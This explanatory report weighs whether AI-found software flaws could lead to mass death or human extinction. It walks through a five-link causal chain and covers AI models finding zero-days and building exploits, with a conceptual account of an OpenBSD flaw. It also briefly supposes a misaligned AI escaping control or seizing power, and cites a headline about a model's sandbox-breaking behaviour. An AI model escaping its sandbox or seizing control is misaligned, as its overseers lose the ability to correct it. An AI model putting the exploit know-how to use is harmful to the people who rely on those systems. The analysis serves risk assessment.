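# Whether AI-found software vulnerabilities could lead to catastrophe or human extinction

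## What is being claimed, and the steps from a software flaw to extinction

AI systems can now find security flaws in widely used software and write code to exploit them. Power grids, hospitals, banks and armies all run on such software. Since the spring of 2026, people in government, the security industry and the AI companies themselves have disagreed about how much harm this could cause. Some expect more of the cybercrime that companies already face. Others expect blackouts that kill very large numbers of people, and a few talk about human extinction.

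Public argument tends to mix these claims together. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists various insiders' odds side by side. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, puts human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which is a different and much vaguer event. Both figures cover AI risk of every kind, including engineered diseases and AI systems that escape control, so neither is an estimate of the risk from hacking alone. But Axios includes devastating cyberattacks in its list of feared routes, and a reader could easily think that the 10% applies to them.

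### From a flaw to an attack

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or hardware that an attacker can use. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes one that was in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for being hard to break into, for 27 years. Computers that exchange data over the internet number the bytes they send. If the receiver has bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, it can report both ranges, so the sender knows that bytes 11 to 14 are missing. OpenBSD keeps a list of these gaps. When a new report arrives, it deletes any gaps that have been filled and, if the report shows a new gap further along, adds it to the end of the list.

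The code checks the end of each reported range but not the start. This is usually harmless. But the byte numbers wrap around to zero after reaching their maximum, and the code compares two of them by subtracting one from the other and looking at the sign. If an attacker claims a start about two billion places away from the real one, the subtraction overflows, and the code treats the start as both lower than the gap and higher than everything received so far. OpenBSD then deletes the only gap on its list, tries to attach a new one to an entry that no longer exists, and crashes.

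The vulnerability here is the faulty code, and the exploit is the specially built message that triggers it. More generally, an exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to enter, disrupt or control a system. Until OpenBSD's developers learned of the flaw, it was a zero-day, a vulnerability its vendor does not yet know about and so has not fixed. The developers have since issued a patch, a software update that removes a vulnerability. But a patch protects only the machines whose owners install it, so attackers can still use a flaw long after the fix is public.

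With this flaw, a stranger could crash an OpenBSD machine repeatedly, which is serious if the machine is a company's firewall, but could not read its files or give it orders. Carlini and colleagues also report a worse flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system, which gave a stranger with no password full control. A worm is malicious software that spreads by itself, breaking into one computer, copying itself there, and using that computer to attack the next. It needs a flaw like the one in FreeBSD, because it cannot spread from a computer it has only crashed.

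So a count of flaws is a poor measure of danger. The team also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many video services use. The discovery was impressive because automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it, but the team thinks an attacker would struggle to build a working exploit from it.

### What changed in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and found nearly all of them without human steering.

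Earlier models could also find flaws, but they were much worse at building exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced working exploits for the Firefox browser twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, they got 181. Expertise also mattered less. Anthropic engineers with no security training set the model to work in the evening and had a complete exploit by morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later named the model's skill at exploit-building, and its ability to join the pieces into a full attack, as one of the main reasons for the restricted release. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for any of this. The hacking ability came with general progress in coding and reasoning, which suggests that other companies' models will gain it too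 as they improve.

These were a company's claims about its own product, and in April outsiders could check only a small part of them. Over 99% of the flaws still had no patch, so Anthropic kept the details secret. It hired professional reviewers, who had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. It also published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings, so that anyone could later confirm it had them at the time. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, has since given some outside support. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead as saying that each round of work with successive Claude models left fewer and subtler bugs to find.

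Anthropic restricted access to the model to give defenders a head start. Eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, got it first, along with more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the work. Carlini and colleagues expect the offence-defence balance (whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more) to favour defenders in the end, because developers will be able to fix bugs before they ship new code. They are less sure about the years before then, and concede that attackers could gain the advantage first if AI companies release such models carelessly.

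By early December 2026, newer models had become the strongest available, and companies were selling them in two forms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model sold under two names. Fable is open to anyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while Mythos is for organisations that pass vetting. OpenAI released a specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November, at first to a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). It released its general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to ordinary paying subscribers on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

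OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in its own risk framework, and tightened the default limits on risky requests for that reason. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) summarises the company's account that the model found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems but solved none of the 15 hardest challenges, and that no model broke a fully protected target. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, then reported on 1 December that GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor had taken over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the testers had switched the safeguards off and no security team was defending the network.

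A head start lasts only until someone else has an equally good model and is less strict about who uses it. Open-weight models are the obvious worry because anyone can download them and bypass their safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that they trail the best closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten. AISI cautions that the estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jump that came with Mythos Preview.

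### Catastrophe, collapse and extinction

How much harm people would suffer is a separate question from what an attacker could do to computers, and the terms for that harm are loose. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, defines catastrophic risk as the risk of widespread and significant harm, "such as several million fatalities" or severe disruption of the global order. Several million deaths would be roughly one person in a thousand, or fewer. Chin treats existential risk, which threatens humanity's long-term potential, as a subset of catastrophic risk, so "catastrophic" can describe both a loss on that scale and human extinction.

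The word "catastrophe" is best reserved for very large harm from which humanity can recover. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the ability to rebuild a civilisation with a worthwhile future. In extinction, no humans survive. Both are existential catastrophes, a term that covers human extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) is the fullest recent attempt to distinguish these outcomes. It argues that the claim that AI could cause severe disruption is weaker than the claim that it could cause extinction or another permanent ending. A disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if some people survived. Human populations are spread across the globe and rely on infrastructure to very different degrees, and many could adapt. Anyone who argues that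 AI could cause extinction therefore needs to identify a further mechanism that would reach the survivors.

It is also hard to show that a collapse is permanent. A society could still recover after centuries, so its failure to recover by a certain date does not prove that it never will. A collapse is recoverable if survivors keep, or can regain, enough capacity for a viable future, even if they never recreate today's institutions and technology.

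Sienicki and Sienicki add another permanent outcome, which they call permanent human disempowerment. People might be numerous and even prosperous, but they would have lost all real influence over the direction of civilisation, with no realistic way to regain it. This could happen without a disaster coming first.

They put the relation between catastrophe and existential catastrophe into a short formula:

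P(existential catastrophe by way of a catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

Q is the probability that humanity avoids every permanent ending, given that the catastrophe has happened. Suppose, for illustration, that two people agree there is a 10% chance of a civilisation-scale cyber catastrophe. If one puts Q at 90% and the other at 99.99%, their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe are 1% and 0.001%. The estimates differ by a factor of a thousand solely because the two people disagree about Q.

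The formula follows from the ordinary rules of probability, and Sienicki and Sienicki offer no numbers to put into it. Their conceptual paper helps sort claims and spot a missing step, but it does not establish how likely any step is.

### The five links

In their general chain, a hazard has real-world effects, the effects spread widely, intervention fails, catastrophe follows, and recovery fails. Applying the same idea to a software flaw gives five links.

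| Link | What has to happen | What could stop the chain there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An AI-found flaw becomes an exploit, and attackers use it against widely used systems before anyone fixes it | Defenders find and patch the flaw first, or other protections block the exploit |
| 2 | Essential services such as electricity, water and communications fail over a large area | Equipment differs from place to place, or operators isolate it and run it by hand |
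| 3 | The failure lasts weeks or months | Engineers restore systems from backups and replace damaged parts within days |
| 4 | Deaths reach a large share of humanity | Unaffected regions send help, and people find other sources of food and water |
| 5 | The survivors die out or never recover | Scattered populations live on and keep enough knowledge and tools to rebuild |

Evidence for one link is not evidence for the next. The findings about Mythos Preview concern the first half of link 1, the step from a flaw to an exploit, and do not show whether attackers would get to use such exploits at scale. Anthropic warned in April that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". That warning concerns serious harm somewhere in links 1 and 2 and does not cover links 4 and 5.

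Other warnings stop at about the same point in the chain. In *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, Goldstein quotes the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who worries mainly that models like Mythos make it much easier for non-state groups to take down critical infrastructure. Hendrycks says power plants and water systems often go years without updates because an update could stop old components from working together or cause cascading failures. Many of these sites depend on industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment such as generators, pumps and refrigeration. This is a reasonable argument about links 1 and 2, but anyone arguing that such attacks could lead to extinction still has to defend the other three links. Chin made a similar but broader criticism in 2025, saying that writers mostly argue for AI extinction risk in vague terms and that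 few explain step by step how today's systems would lead to extinction.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two ways that link 2 can happen. In a common-mode failure, many services fail together because they share a weakness, as they might if power companies in ten countries all ran the same faulty program. In a cascade, the failure of one service causes others to fail. For example, the electricity fails, then the telephone network, and then the repair crews cannot coordinate. Assessing the two requires different evidence, because common-mode failure depends on how much software is shared and a cascade depends on how tightly services rely on one another. An attack could involve both.

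Multiplying together a probability for each link gives an estimate that deserves little trust unless there is evidence behind each link, because small differences in the guesses compound into large differences in the result. With five links, a probability of one in two for each gives about 3% for the whole chain, while one in ten for each gives one in 100,000.

People using this method can also easily set each of the five probabilities too low, by forgetting that each one has to assume the earlier steps have already happened. If an attack has kept the power off across a continent for months, then either the attackers were far more capable than today's or the repairs went far worse than engineers expect. Deaths on a huge scale are more likely in those conditions than they seem today.

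And one chain is not the whole risk. Cutting a link removes the danger only along routes that need it.

### Two branches that skip links

The first branch is nuclear war. An attack on military computers, or an attack on civilian computers that a government interprets as the start of a war, might lead a nuclear-armed state to launch its weapons. Links 2 and 3 are then unnecessary, because the weapons and their aftermath would cause mass deaths without a long blackout. Links 4 and 5 still apply. A nuclear war would be an existential catastrophe only if it killed a large share of humanity and the survivors then died out or failed to recover.

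The other branch is a seizure of power. A small group could use AI hacking ability to take control of weapons, money, communications or the computers that run AI itself. So could a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. This branch can skip links 2, 3 and 4. Essential services might keep running, since whoever took over might well want them, and the takeover need not kill large numbers of people. It would still be existential if it were permanent, as in the disempowerment that Sienicki and Sienicki describe. Their formula for catastrophes leaves such cases out, and they add a separate term to count them. A seizure of power that ended in mass killing would be existential more directly.

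There are three positions on where these steps could lead. The first is that no plausible chain of events leads from cyberattacks to human extinction, however capable the attackers become. The second is that AI-driven attacks could cause worse disasters than any cyberattack so far, possibly including mass deaths, but humanity would recover. The third is that AI hacking ability is dangerous mainly as a risk factor, meaning that it raises the probability of an existential catastrophe indirectly, by making nuclear war or a seizure of power more likely.

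## The case that cyberattacks have no plausible path to extinction

James Lewis states the first of these positions most plainly. In a 2026 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), he wrote that Mythos "does not create existential risk" and that no AI product does. He thinks the leading hacking powers have probably been able to find and exploit flaws for years, and that Mythos makes this cheaper.

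Some other sceptics doubt that human hackers with AI tools could cause more than $1 trillion of damage a year for over five years, at least before AI transforms the economy. They also reject the idea that such hackers could cause an existential disaster. But they make exceptions for an AI that escapes its developers and for a state that uses cyber weapons to dominate everyone else.

Two remarks from October 2025 are narrower still, because neither was about extinction. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, John Halstead, a research fellow at the AI policy centre GovAI, said that past damage from cyberattacks "just doesn't seem all that big". Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, said he was not worried, though he expected AI to get better at cyberattacks.

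Together these writers supply a case with five premises, though no single one of them argues for all five.

1. Past damage is small on a world scale. Halstead made this point about single attacks. A reinsurance broker and researcher, Tom Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, has compiled a record of losses that supports it.
2. People can usually undo digital damage. Johansmeyer, in *How Reversibility Differentiates Cyber from Kinetic Warfare*, argues this from cases in the energy industry.
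3. Attackers who want money or advantage do not want extinction. Lewis argues that criminals go where the returns are, and it is a short step from there to say that they gain nothing by killing everyone they could rob.
4. States hold back because they fear retaliation. Lewis argued this in 2020, in CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, written for a Washington think tank, and repeated it in 2026.
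5. Defenders spend more as losses grow. The sceptics who doubt the $1 trillion figure lean on this most heavily. Lewis accepts only part of it.

If all five hold, attackers have little reason to start a disaster large enough to cause extinction, and defenders can contain a smaller one.

### What cyberattacks have cost so far

Published estimates of the yearly cost of cybercrime run from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Many come from security companies, for which large numbers are good publicity. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviews 27 estimates and then builds its own from three parts. Scaling a British government survey of businesses up to the whole world gives about $200 billion a year in stolen money and repair costs. Scaling up an American academic survey of individuals in the same way gives another $200 billion, and security spending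 adds roughly $100 billion. The total is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

The central estimate is less than half of one per cent of the world economy's annual output, which is more than $100 trillion. It covers online fraud as well as hacking, so it includes losses that software flaws didn't cause. But it leaves out lost business, stolen trade secrets and any deaths that follow when an attack disrupts a hospital, as too hard to measure.

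The figure is also very uncertain. In 2024 the FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses, mostly from Americans. If victims report one loss in ten and other countries lose money in proportion to their GDP, the world's direct losses come to about $630 billion. If victims report nine in ten, the total is about $70 billion. According to the paper, this uncertainty is too wide for anyone to directly detect a modest AI-driven rise in the totals, even though a 20% rise would mean another $100 billion a year. AI could therefore already be making cybercrime noticeably worse without the totals showing it.

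Yearly totals mostly add up many small crimes, but the largest single events matter more to the question of extinction. Johansmeyer lists 24 of these "cyber catastrophes" since 1998, each of which caused at least $800 million of economic loss (in 2025 dollars) across a significant number of victims. That is a low bar, but it is how insurers use the word. According to Columbia University's *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026), the United States alone has about 70 property catastrophes a year, and most are minor. Lewis's 2020 statement that there had never been a catastrophic cyberattack doesn't contradict Johansmeyer's list, because Lewis counts only events with mass casualties and destruction.

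In *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes*, Johansmeyer had earlier put the combined cost at $300 billion over 25 years, an average of $12 billion a year. Nine other events on Johansmeyer's 2026 list cost at least as much as NotPetya, the 2017 malware that did about $10 billion of damage and that Halstead had suggested might be the costliest attack ever. In *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, Johansmeyer writes that small catastrophes are becoming more common but still considers them economically manageable.

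He acknowledges that his data are weak. The 2026 list draws on 93 estimates from 20 sources, and the sources covering the most events are popular "worst viruses ever" articles. For ten events he found either one figure or several copies of the same figure. He used his own judgement to exclude outliers. But even if the true losses were ten times higher, they would average $120 billion a year, only about a tenth of one per cent of today's world output.

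Even hypothetical attacks are fairly small on this scale. Johansmeyer cites a 2023 scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's of London, in which an attack on the global financial system costs the world $3.5 trillion over five years. He gives such extrapolations little credit, but even if this one were accurate, the loss would average $700 billion a year, under one per cent of world output. That would ruin many companies and cause a lot of hardship, but it wouldn't come close to ending civilisation.

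The record of past attacks cannot show how bad an attack could get if the attackers were more capable or had different aims. Financial losses are also a poor proxy for deaths. The sceptical case is stronger without Lewis's 2020 claim that nobody had ever died from a cyberattack, because a patient who dies after an attack delays their operation may never be counted as a victim. The argument needs only that such deaths have been few compared with those from wars and pandemics.

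### Repairing software and repairing buildings

Johansmeyer attributes the modest losses to people's ability to reverse most digital damage quickly. *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* (Johansmeyer, 2024) compares cyberattacks with storms, and Johansmeyer later used Hurricane Ida as an example. The storm left tens of thousands of separate places in need of physical repair, and crews had to clear debris before they could reach some of them. An attack may disable as many computers, but one patch or clean copy of the software can often fix thousands of machines.

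Johansmeyer's main case is the Colonial Pipeline attack of May 2021. Criminals used ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, against a company that moves fuel across the United States. People feared shortages and rising prices. According to Small Wars Journal, the pipeline was running again in five days and the insured loss was only around $10 million. Johansmeyer compares this with a missile strike on the Syvash wind farm in Ukraine, where the damaged equipment had to be rebuilt before it could work again.

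Lewis makes a related argument about whole economies. Before the Second World War, planners expected bombing to break civilian morale and industrial production, but according to his CSIS article, resistance hardened and factories recovered. He expects modern economies to be harder to damage than they look, because they have many targets with different configurations, and people to improvise around whatever does break.

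These are good reasons to expect a short outage from a typical attack. But Colonial recovered fast because the attack did little physical damage, and Lewis acknowledges that a handful of cyberattacks have damaged equipment. If an attacker can make a machine destroy itself, restoring the software does not repair the machine. The wartime comparison is also limited, because the bombed factories still had workers, suppliers and a government organising the repairs. So the argument does not rule out a long outage if an attack ruins enough equipment at once or keeps the repair crews from working.

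### Who would want extinction

Lewis's argument about criminals has changed since 2020, when he relied heavily on capability. He wrote then that non-state groups and most countries could not cause physical damage with a cyberattack, and that people had been predicting for over a decade that they would be able to within two or three years. He added that the skilled criminals who might manage it had no financial reason to try.

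In the 2026 CEPA article, he expects Mythos-like tools to mainly benefit countries and criminal groups that have lacked the resources for serious hacking. He also expects established criminals to attack more targets because each attack will cost them less. He worries particularly about banks, which have protected themselves better than most. None of this makes extinction profitable, and a ransomware gang depends on victims who can pay. But part of the 2020 argument was that most would-be attackers lacked the skill, and he now expects AI to supply some of it. The argument therefore depends more on attackers having no motive to cause extinction.

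The obvious test is whether anyone does want to end humanity. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, examined this for terrorists and other violent non-state groups. Among eight billion people, they argue, it is almost certain that at least a handful want everyone dead, whether from despair, delusion or a private belief system. They also describe three sets of ideas that could bring a group to the same conclusion:

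- Some apocalyptic movements believe that the present world must end so that a better one can begin. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which hoped to set off an apocalyptic war, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands.
- Some extreme environmentalists think that other species can flourish only if humans disappear. One group, RISE, planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of its own.
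- A strong form of negative utilitarianism, the moral view that reducing suffering is what matters, could in principle recommend ending all human life. Kallenborn and Ackerman found no violent group that had explicitly adopted it.

Some attackers do want extinction, but Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that a lone individual would find it very hard to do existential harm. A group has a better chance, but its members must all share the aim, and few ideologies can persuade a whole group to adopt it. They conclude that the likelihood of terrorists causing existential harm is "extremely low" in the near to medium term, though such harm is possible in theory.

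AI tools could weaken this protection by doing some of the work that used to need a skilled accomplice. The Anthropic engineers who had no security training and woke up to a finished exploit are an early example. But producing an exploit is very far from destroying civilisation. Kallenborn and Ackerman discuss engineered microbes, superintelligent AI and self-replicating nanorobots as weapons that terrorists might use directly against humanity. They treat hacking mainly as a way for terrorists to turn a state's nuclear weapons to their own purposes. As the sceptics would predict, they do not propose an attack on civilian software as a way to kill everyone.

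The argument also leaves out unintended harm, and a better count of fanatics would not fix that. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe a route they call "systemic harm", in which an attack with limited aims leaves the world less able to deal with some other existential threat. Their example is a terrorist disease that leads frightened governments to restrict biological research, so that scientists are less prepared for the next pandemic. They think this needs little skill from the terrorist but a great deal of bad luck. A hacker's software, too, can do more damage than the hacker intended once it spreads.

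### Why states hold back

The countries with the best hackers could do much more damage than criminals. Lewis thinks an unspoken "political ceiling" keeps them from launching attacks that could escalate into a larger conflict. In the CSIS article he added that attackers cannot be sure of staying anonymous. They accept that risk for spying and political pressure, but he thinks they will not accept it for an attack that would bring massive retaliation. He also wrote that no cyber operation had yet caused an unintended escalation, and took this as a sign that advanced states keep their operations under control.

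Past losses are consistent with this view. Johansmeyer estimates in *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* that cyber catastrophes caused by state attackers cost $40 billion over 26 years, which is a small amount of damage given that governments employ thousands of hackers.

However, Lewis says the ceiling applies in the absence of armed conflict. He expects states that acquire Mythos-like tools to begin by hiding malicious code in their opponents' networks for future use, and warns that the full risk may not be apparent at first. States could therefore show restraint for years while accumulating hidden access, which a government might use all at once in a war. The threat of retaliation would also do little to deter people like the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, who wanted a war.

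### Whether defenders would keep up

Technology companies might lose $10 trillion or more of their market value if AI could defeat common security measures, so sceptics expect them to spend vast sums to prevent it, with governments and new security firms joining in. A defender who spends $100 million searching a program for flaws should find most of what an attacker finds for $10 million, and can search before the program goes on sale. Much of today's infrastructure is insecure because attacks have been too rare and caused too little financial damage to justify fixing it, so a worse threat would prompt many easy repairs. Sceptics think people who fear a disaster overlook the trillions of dollars available to defenders.

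Schneier is also optimistic, for a more technical reason. Attackers and defenders can both use AI to find flaws, but a defender who finds one fixes it. He told Transformer that within ten years, programming tools might automatically find and remove flaws before software is released. He called the period before then "kind of scary".

Lewis is much less hopeful about patching. He says today's networks already have too many flaws for anyone to secure them, and he wants governments to disrupt and punish attackers instead. But he thinks intolerable disruption from attacks might finally force people to take security seriously.

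The spending argument works best when losses rise gradually, giving everyone time to react. Its proponents concede that attackers would do the most harm by building up capabilities in private and releasing many of them at once. They doubt that ordinary criminals have the patience or coordination for this, which seems right, but an intelligence agency has both. Money also reaches some defenders sooner than others. Lukosiute and colleagues call for more study of how well AI defences will serve poorly funded government agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and organisations in developing countries.

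Some of the reassuring arguments made in October 2025 depended on the limits of AI at the time. Schneier said that experiments in which people told an AI to break into a network had not produced great results. AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on a hardened but unguarded network have since made that remark out of date. Schneier's comments also came six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so they are poor evidence of what he would say about it. Halstead thought that getting into the most secure systems would need something close to AGI, meaning AI that matches humans across most kinds of mental work. In later work with Lukosiute and Righetti, Halstead shifted emphasis from the size of the largest attack to the accumulation of many small crimes, and showed how a fairly small AI effect could cost $100 billion a year. That work takes no position on extinction.

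### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Most of this evidence concerns whether a disaster starts and how long it lasts. Less of it concerns the last two links, mass death and the fate of the survivors. For those, sceptics can cite *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation.

Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse of society that left survivors.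 They examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate.

The RAND team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with close to 100% lethality. The attacker would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. The team wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

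Heating the climate came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Industry can already make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. According to Vermeer, a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people produce each year, would make the Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat but could not say how AI would be instrumental in it.

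They concluded that extinction is implausible in all three scenarios unless some actor deliberately seeks it. To kill everyone, an AI would need four things: the aim of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to keep running without human maintenance, and enough skill at persuasion to get human help and avoid discovery. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone will build an AI with all four, possibly by accident.

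The study supports the sceptics only indirectly, because it did not treat a cyberattack on civilian systems as a separate scenario. But it set out to describe how humans could go extinct and found no way for the world's 12,000 nuclear warheads to cause it, so a long power cut seems a poor candidate. Its finding about intent also partly answers the worry about accidents, since extinction would take repeated, deliberate efforts against the survivors.

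RAND's report gives less support to the broader claim that cyberattacks pose no existential risk. Its test excluded permanent collapse and permanent loss of human control, which are both existential catastrophes. RAND also warned that attackers might combine methods, and that a population reduced by one catastrophe could die out in the next. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI already in control of the world would have unlimited time to reach the survivors. That objection concerns AI takeover, for which several sceptics already make an exception.

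### Multiplying the links

The example below uses invented numbers to show how much the sceptical argument can establish. Each number is the probability of a link, given that the earlier links have happened.

| Link | Ordinary conditions | With a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attackers use exploits against widely used systems | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2. Essential services fail over a large area | 0.1 | 0.1 |
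| 3. The failure lasts weeks or months | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| 4. Deaths reach a large share of humanity | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 5. The survivors die out or never recover | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| The whole chain | 1 in 4 million | about 1 in 13,000 |

The middle column shows roughly the numbers a sceptic might choose. On this view, large attacks are fairly likely, but engineers restore services, other regions send food and medicine, and some people survive whatever happens. Multiplying the five numbers gives a one in four million chance of extinction.

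The right-hand column shows the probabilities if another disaster, such as a world war, happens at the same time. In a world war, the enemy would attack again whenever engineers restored a system, the factories that make spare parts would be under fire, and the countries that would normally send aid would be fighting or starving too. As a result, the last three probabilities rise by factors of 6, 10 and 5, which makes the final result 300 times higher even though none of the three is above 0.3.

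Even a one-in-ten chance that the common cause is present would raise the overall probability to about 1 in 130,000, about thirty times the sceptic's figure. The common cause would account for about 97% of that risk, which an estimate based only on ordinary conditions would miss.

This is why the lack of a demonstrated path does not establish that no path exists. The catastrophes Johansmeyer examined and the quick restart at Colonial Pipeline are good evidence for the middle column. But they come from years in which the great powers were not at war with one another, so they provide very little evidence about the right-hand column. To show that no path exists, a sceptic would have to rule out every common cause that could connect the later links, and none of the five premises does that.

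The years without a disaster are also weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a catastrophic cyberattack, in Lewis's sense of mass casualties and destruction, had an 11% chance of happening each year. There would still be about a one in twenty chance of going 25 years without one. So the record Lewis pointed to in 2020 is evidence against a very high yearly risk, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. It is even weaker evidence about extinction because, as Kallenborn and Ackerman note, nobody would be left to record it.

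### The burden of proof

Sceptics can reasonably reply that the factor of 300 came from assuming a common cause, and that the same assumption would make almost any hazard look dangerous. If the mere possibility of an unknown connection were enough, people would have to take every imaginable route to extinction seriously, with no way to choose between them. It is up to whoever alleges a path to name the common cause and give evidence that it could have the effect the argument requires.

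History makes this demand more reasonable. In the CSIS article, Lewis traces predictions of cyber catastrophe back to the mid-1990s. He writes that the man who wrote one of the first reports later said he had warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", when it was clear that none was coming, because he hoped to scare people into action. After 25 years of failed warnings, Lewis thought analysts should invoke catastrophe "cautiously, if at all".

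A sceptic can add that if the common cause is a world war, the war would do most of the killing and most of the damage to recovery. The cyberattack would be one weapon among many, so it seems odd to call the result extinction by hacking. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a wave of AI-assisted cybercrime could end humanity by itself, since they still have to explain what would stop repairs, block aid and kill the last survivors. But a sceptic who argues this way concedes that hacking might contribute to extinction, for instance by helping to start the war.

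It also falls short of Lewis's flat statement that no AI product creates existential risk. The burden of proof determines who has to argue next, but the lack of an argument does not make the probability zero. On the evidence here, sceptics can fairly say that nobody has shown a plausible path from ordinary cyberattacks to extinction, and that the chance of extinction by that route looks very small. Sceptics who exempt rogue AI and world domination by one state have a more defensible position. In those cases the attacker could keep blocking repairs and aid for as long as it stayed in control, so it would itself be the common cause.

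## The case that the danger is real but stops short of extinction

Many security specialists agree with the sceptics that hacking will not end humanity, but think governments and companies are badly underprepared. Robert Lee, chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, took this position in a November 2026 Financial Times article. According to a summary by the Romanian news channel Antena 3, he considers the situation less serious than people like to imagine but worse than most realise. He believes defenders could win but expects that they won't.

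Lee complains that the leaders of AI companies dwell on theoretical catastrophes while states and criminals are already using AI to improve ordinary attacks. He is most concerned about the machinery in power stations, factories and water plants, which used to take rare expertise and months of expensive planning to attack. The United States and Israel prepared for years before using the Stuxnet virus against Iran's nuclear programme in 2009, and built a physical replica of the Iranian centrifuge systems to test it on. Hackers can now have a language model read the equipment manuals and study past accidents. Because this equipment was so hard to attack, many operators never protected it well.

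Lee's view does not rule out deaths. *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, Adevărul's Romanian account of the same article, takes its title from a prediction that "we will see loss of life".

People still run most of the cyberattacks already under way. The security company Orange Cyberdefense counted about 1,500 cases of cyber extortion in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025, then 7,500 in just the first nine months of 2026. Some of this year's attackers may have used AI tools, but the company found no case in which AI ran the whole attack. So the problem was growing quickly before AI could have contributed much, and we can't tell from these figures how much AI has added since.

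Better evidence of AI's role comes from an FBI warning of 13 November about ARTEX, a free program that connects existing AI models to hacking tools. The operator supplies a target and the software works out how to reach it. People chose the victims in two attacks described in enikos.gr's *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek summary of a Washington Post article. In one, hackers used ARTEX to steal the personal details of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In the other, hackers broke into a cloud backup company and used its connections to try to enter more than 2,250 customers' Microsoft 365 systems.

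### Does talk of doomsday get in the way?

Critics called warnings of cyber catastrophe a distraction even before Mythos Preview. In November 2024, the British press reported that a minister would accuse Russia of being ready to cripple Britain with cyberattacks. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) argued that such language drew attention away from more practical work. *AI and Cyber*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, makes the same criticism of extinction forecasts and adds that they overlook what defenders can do with AI.

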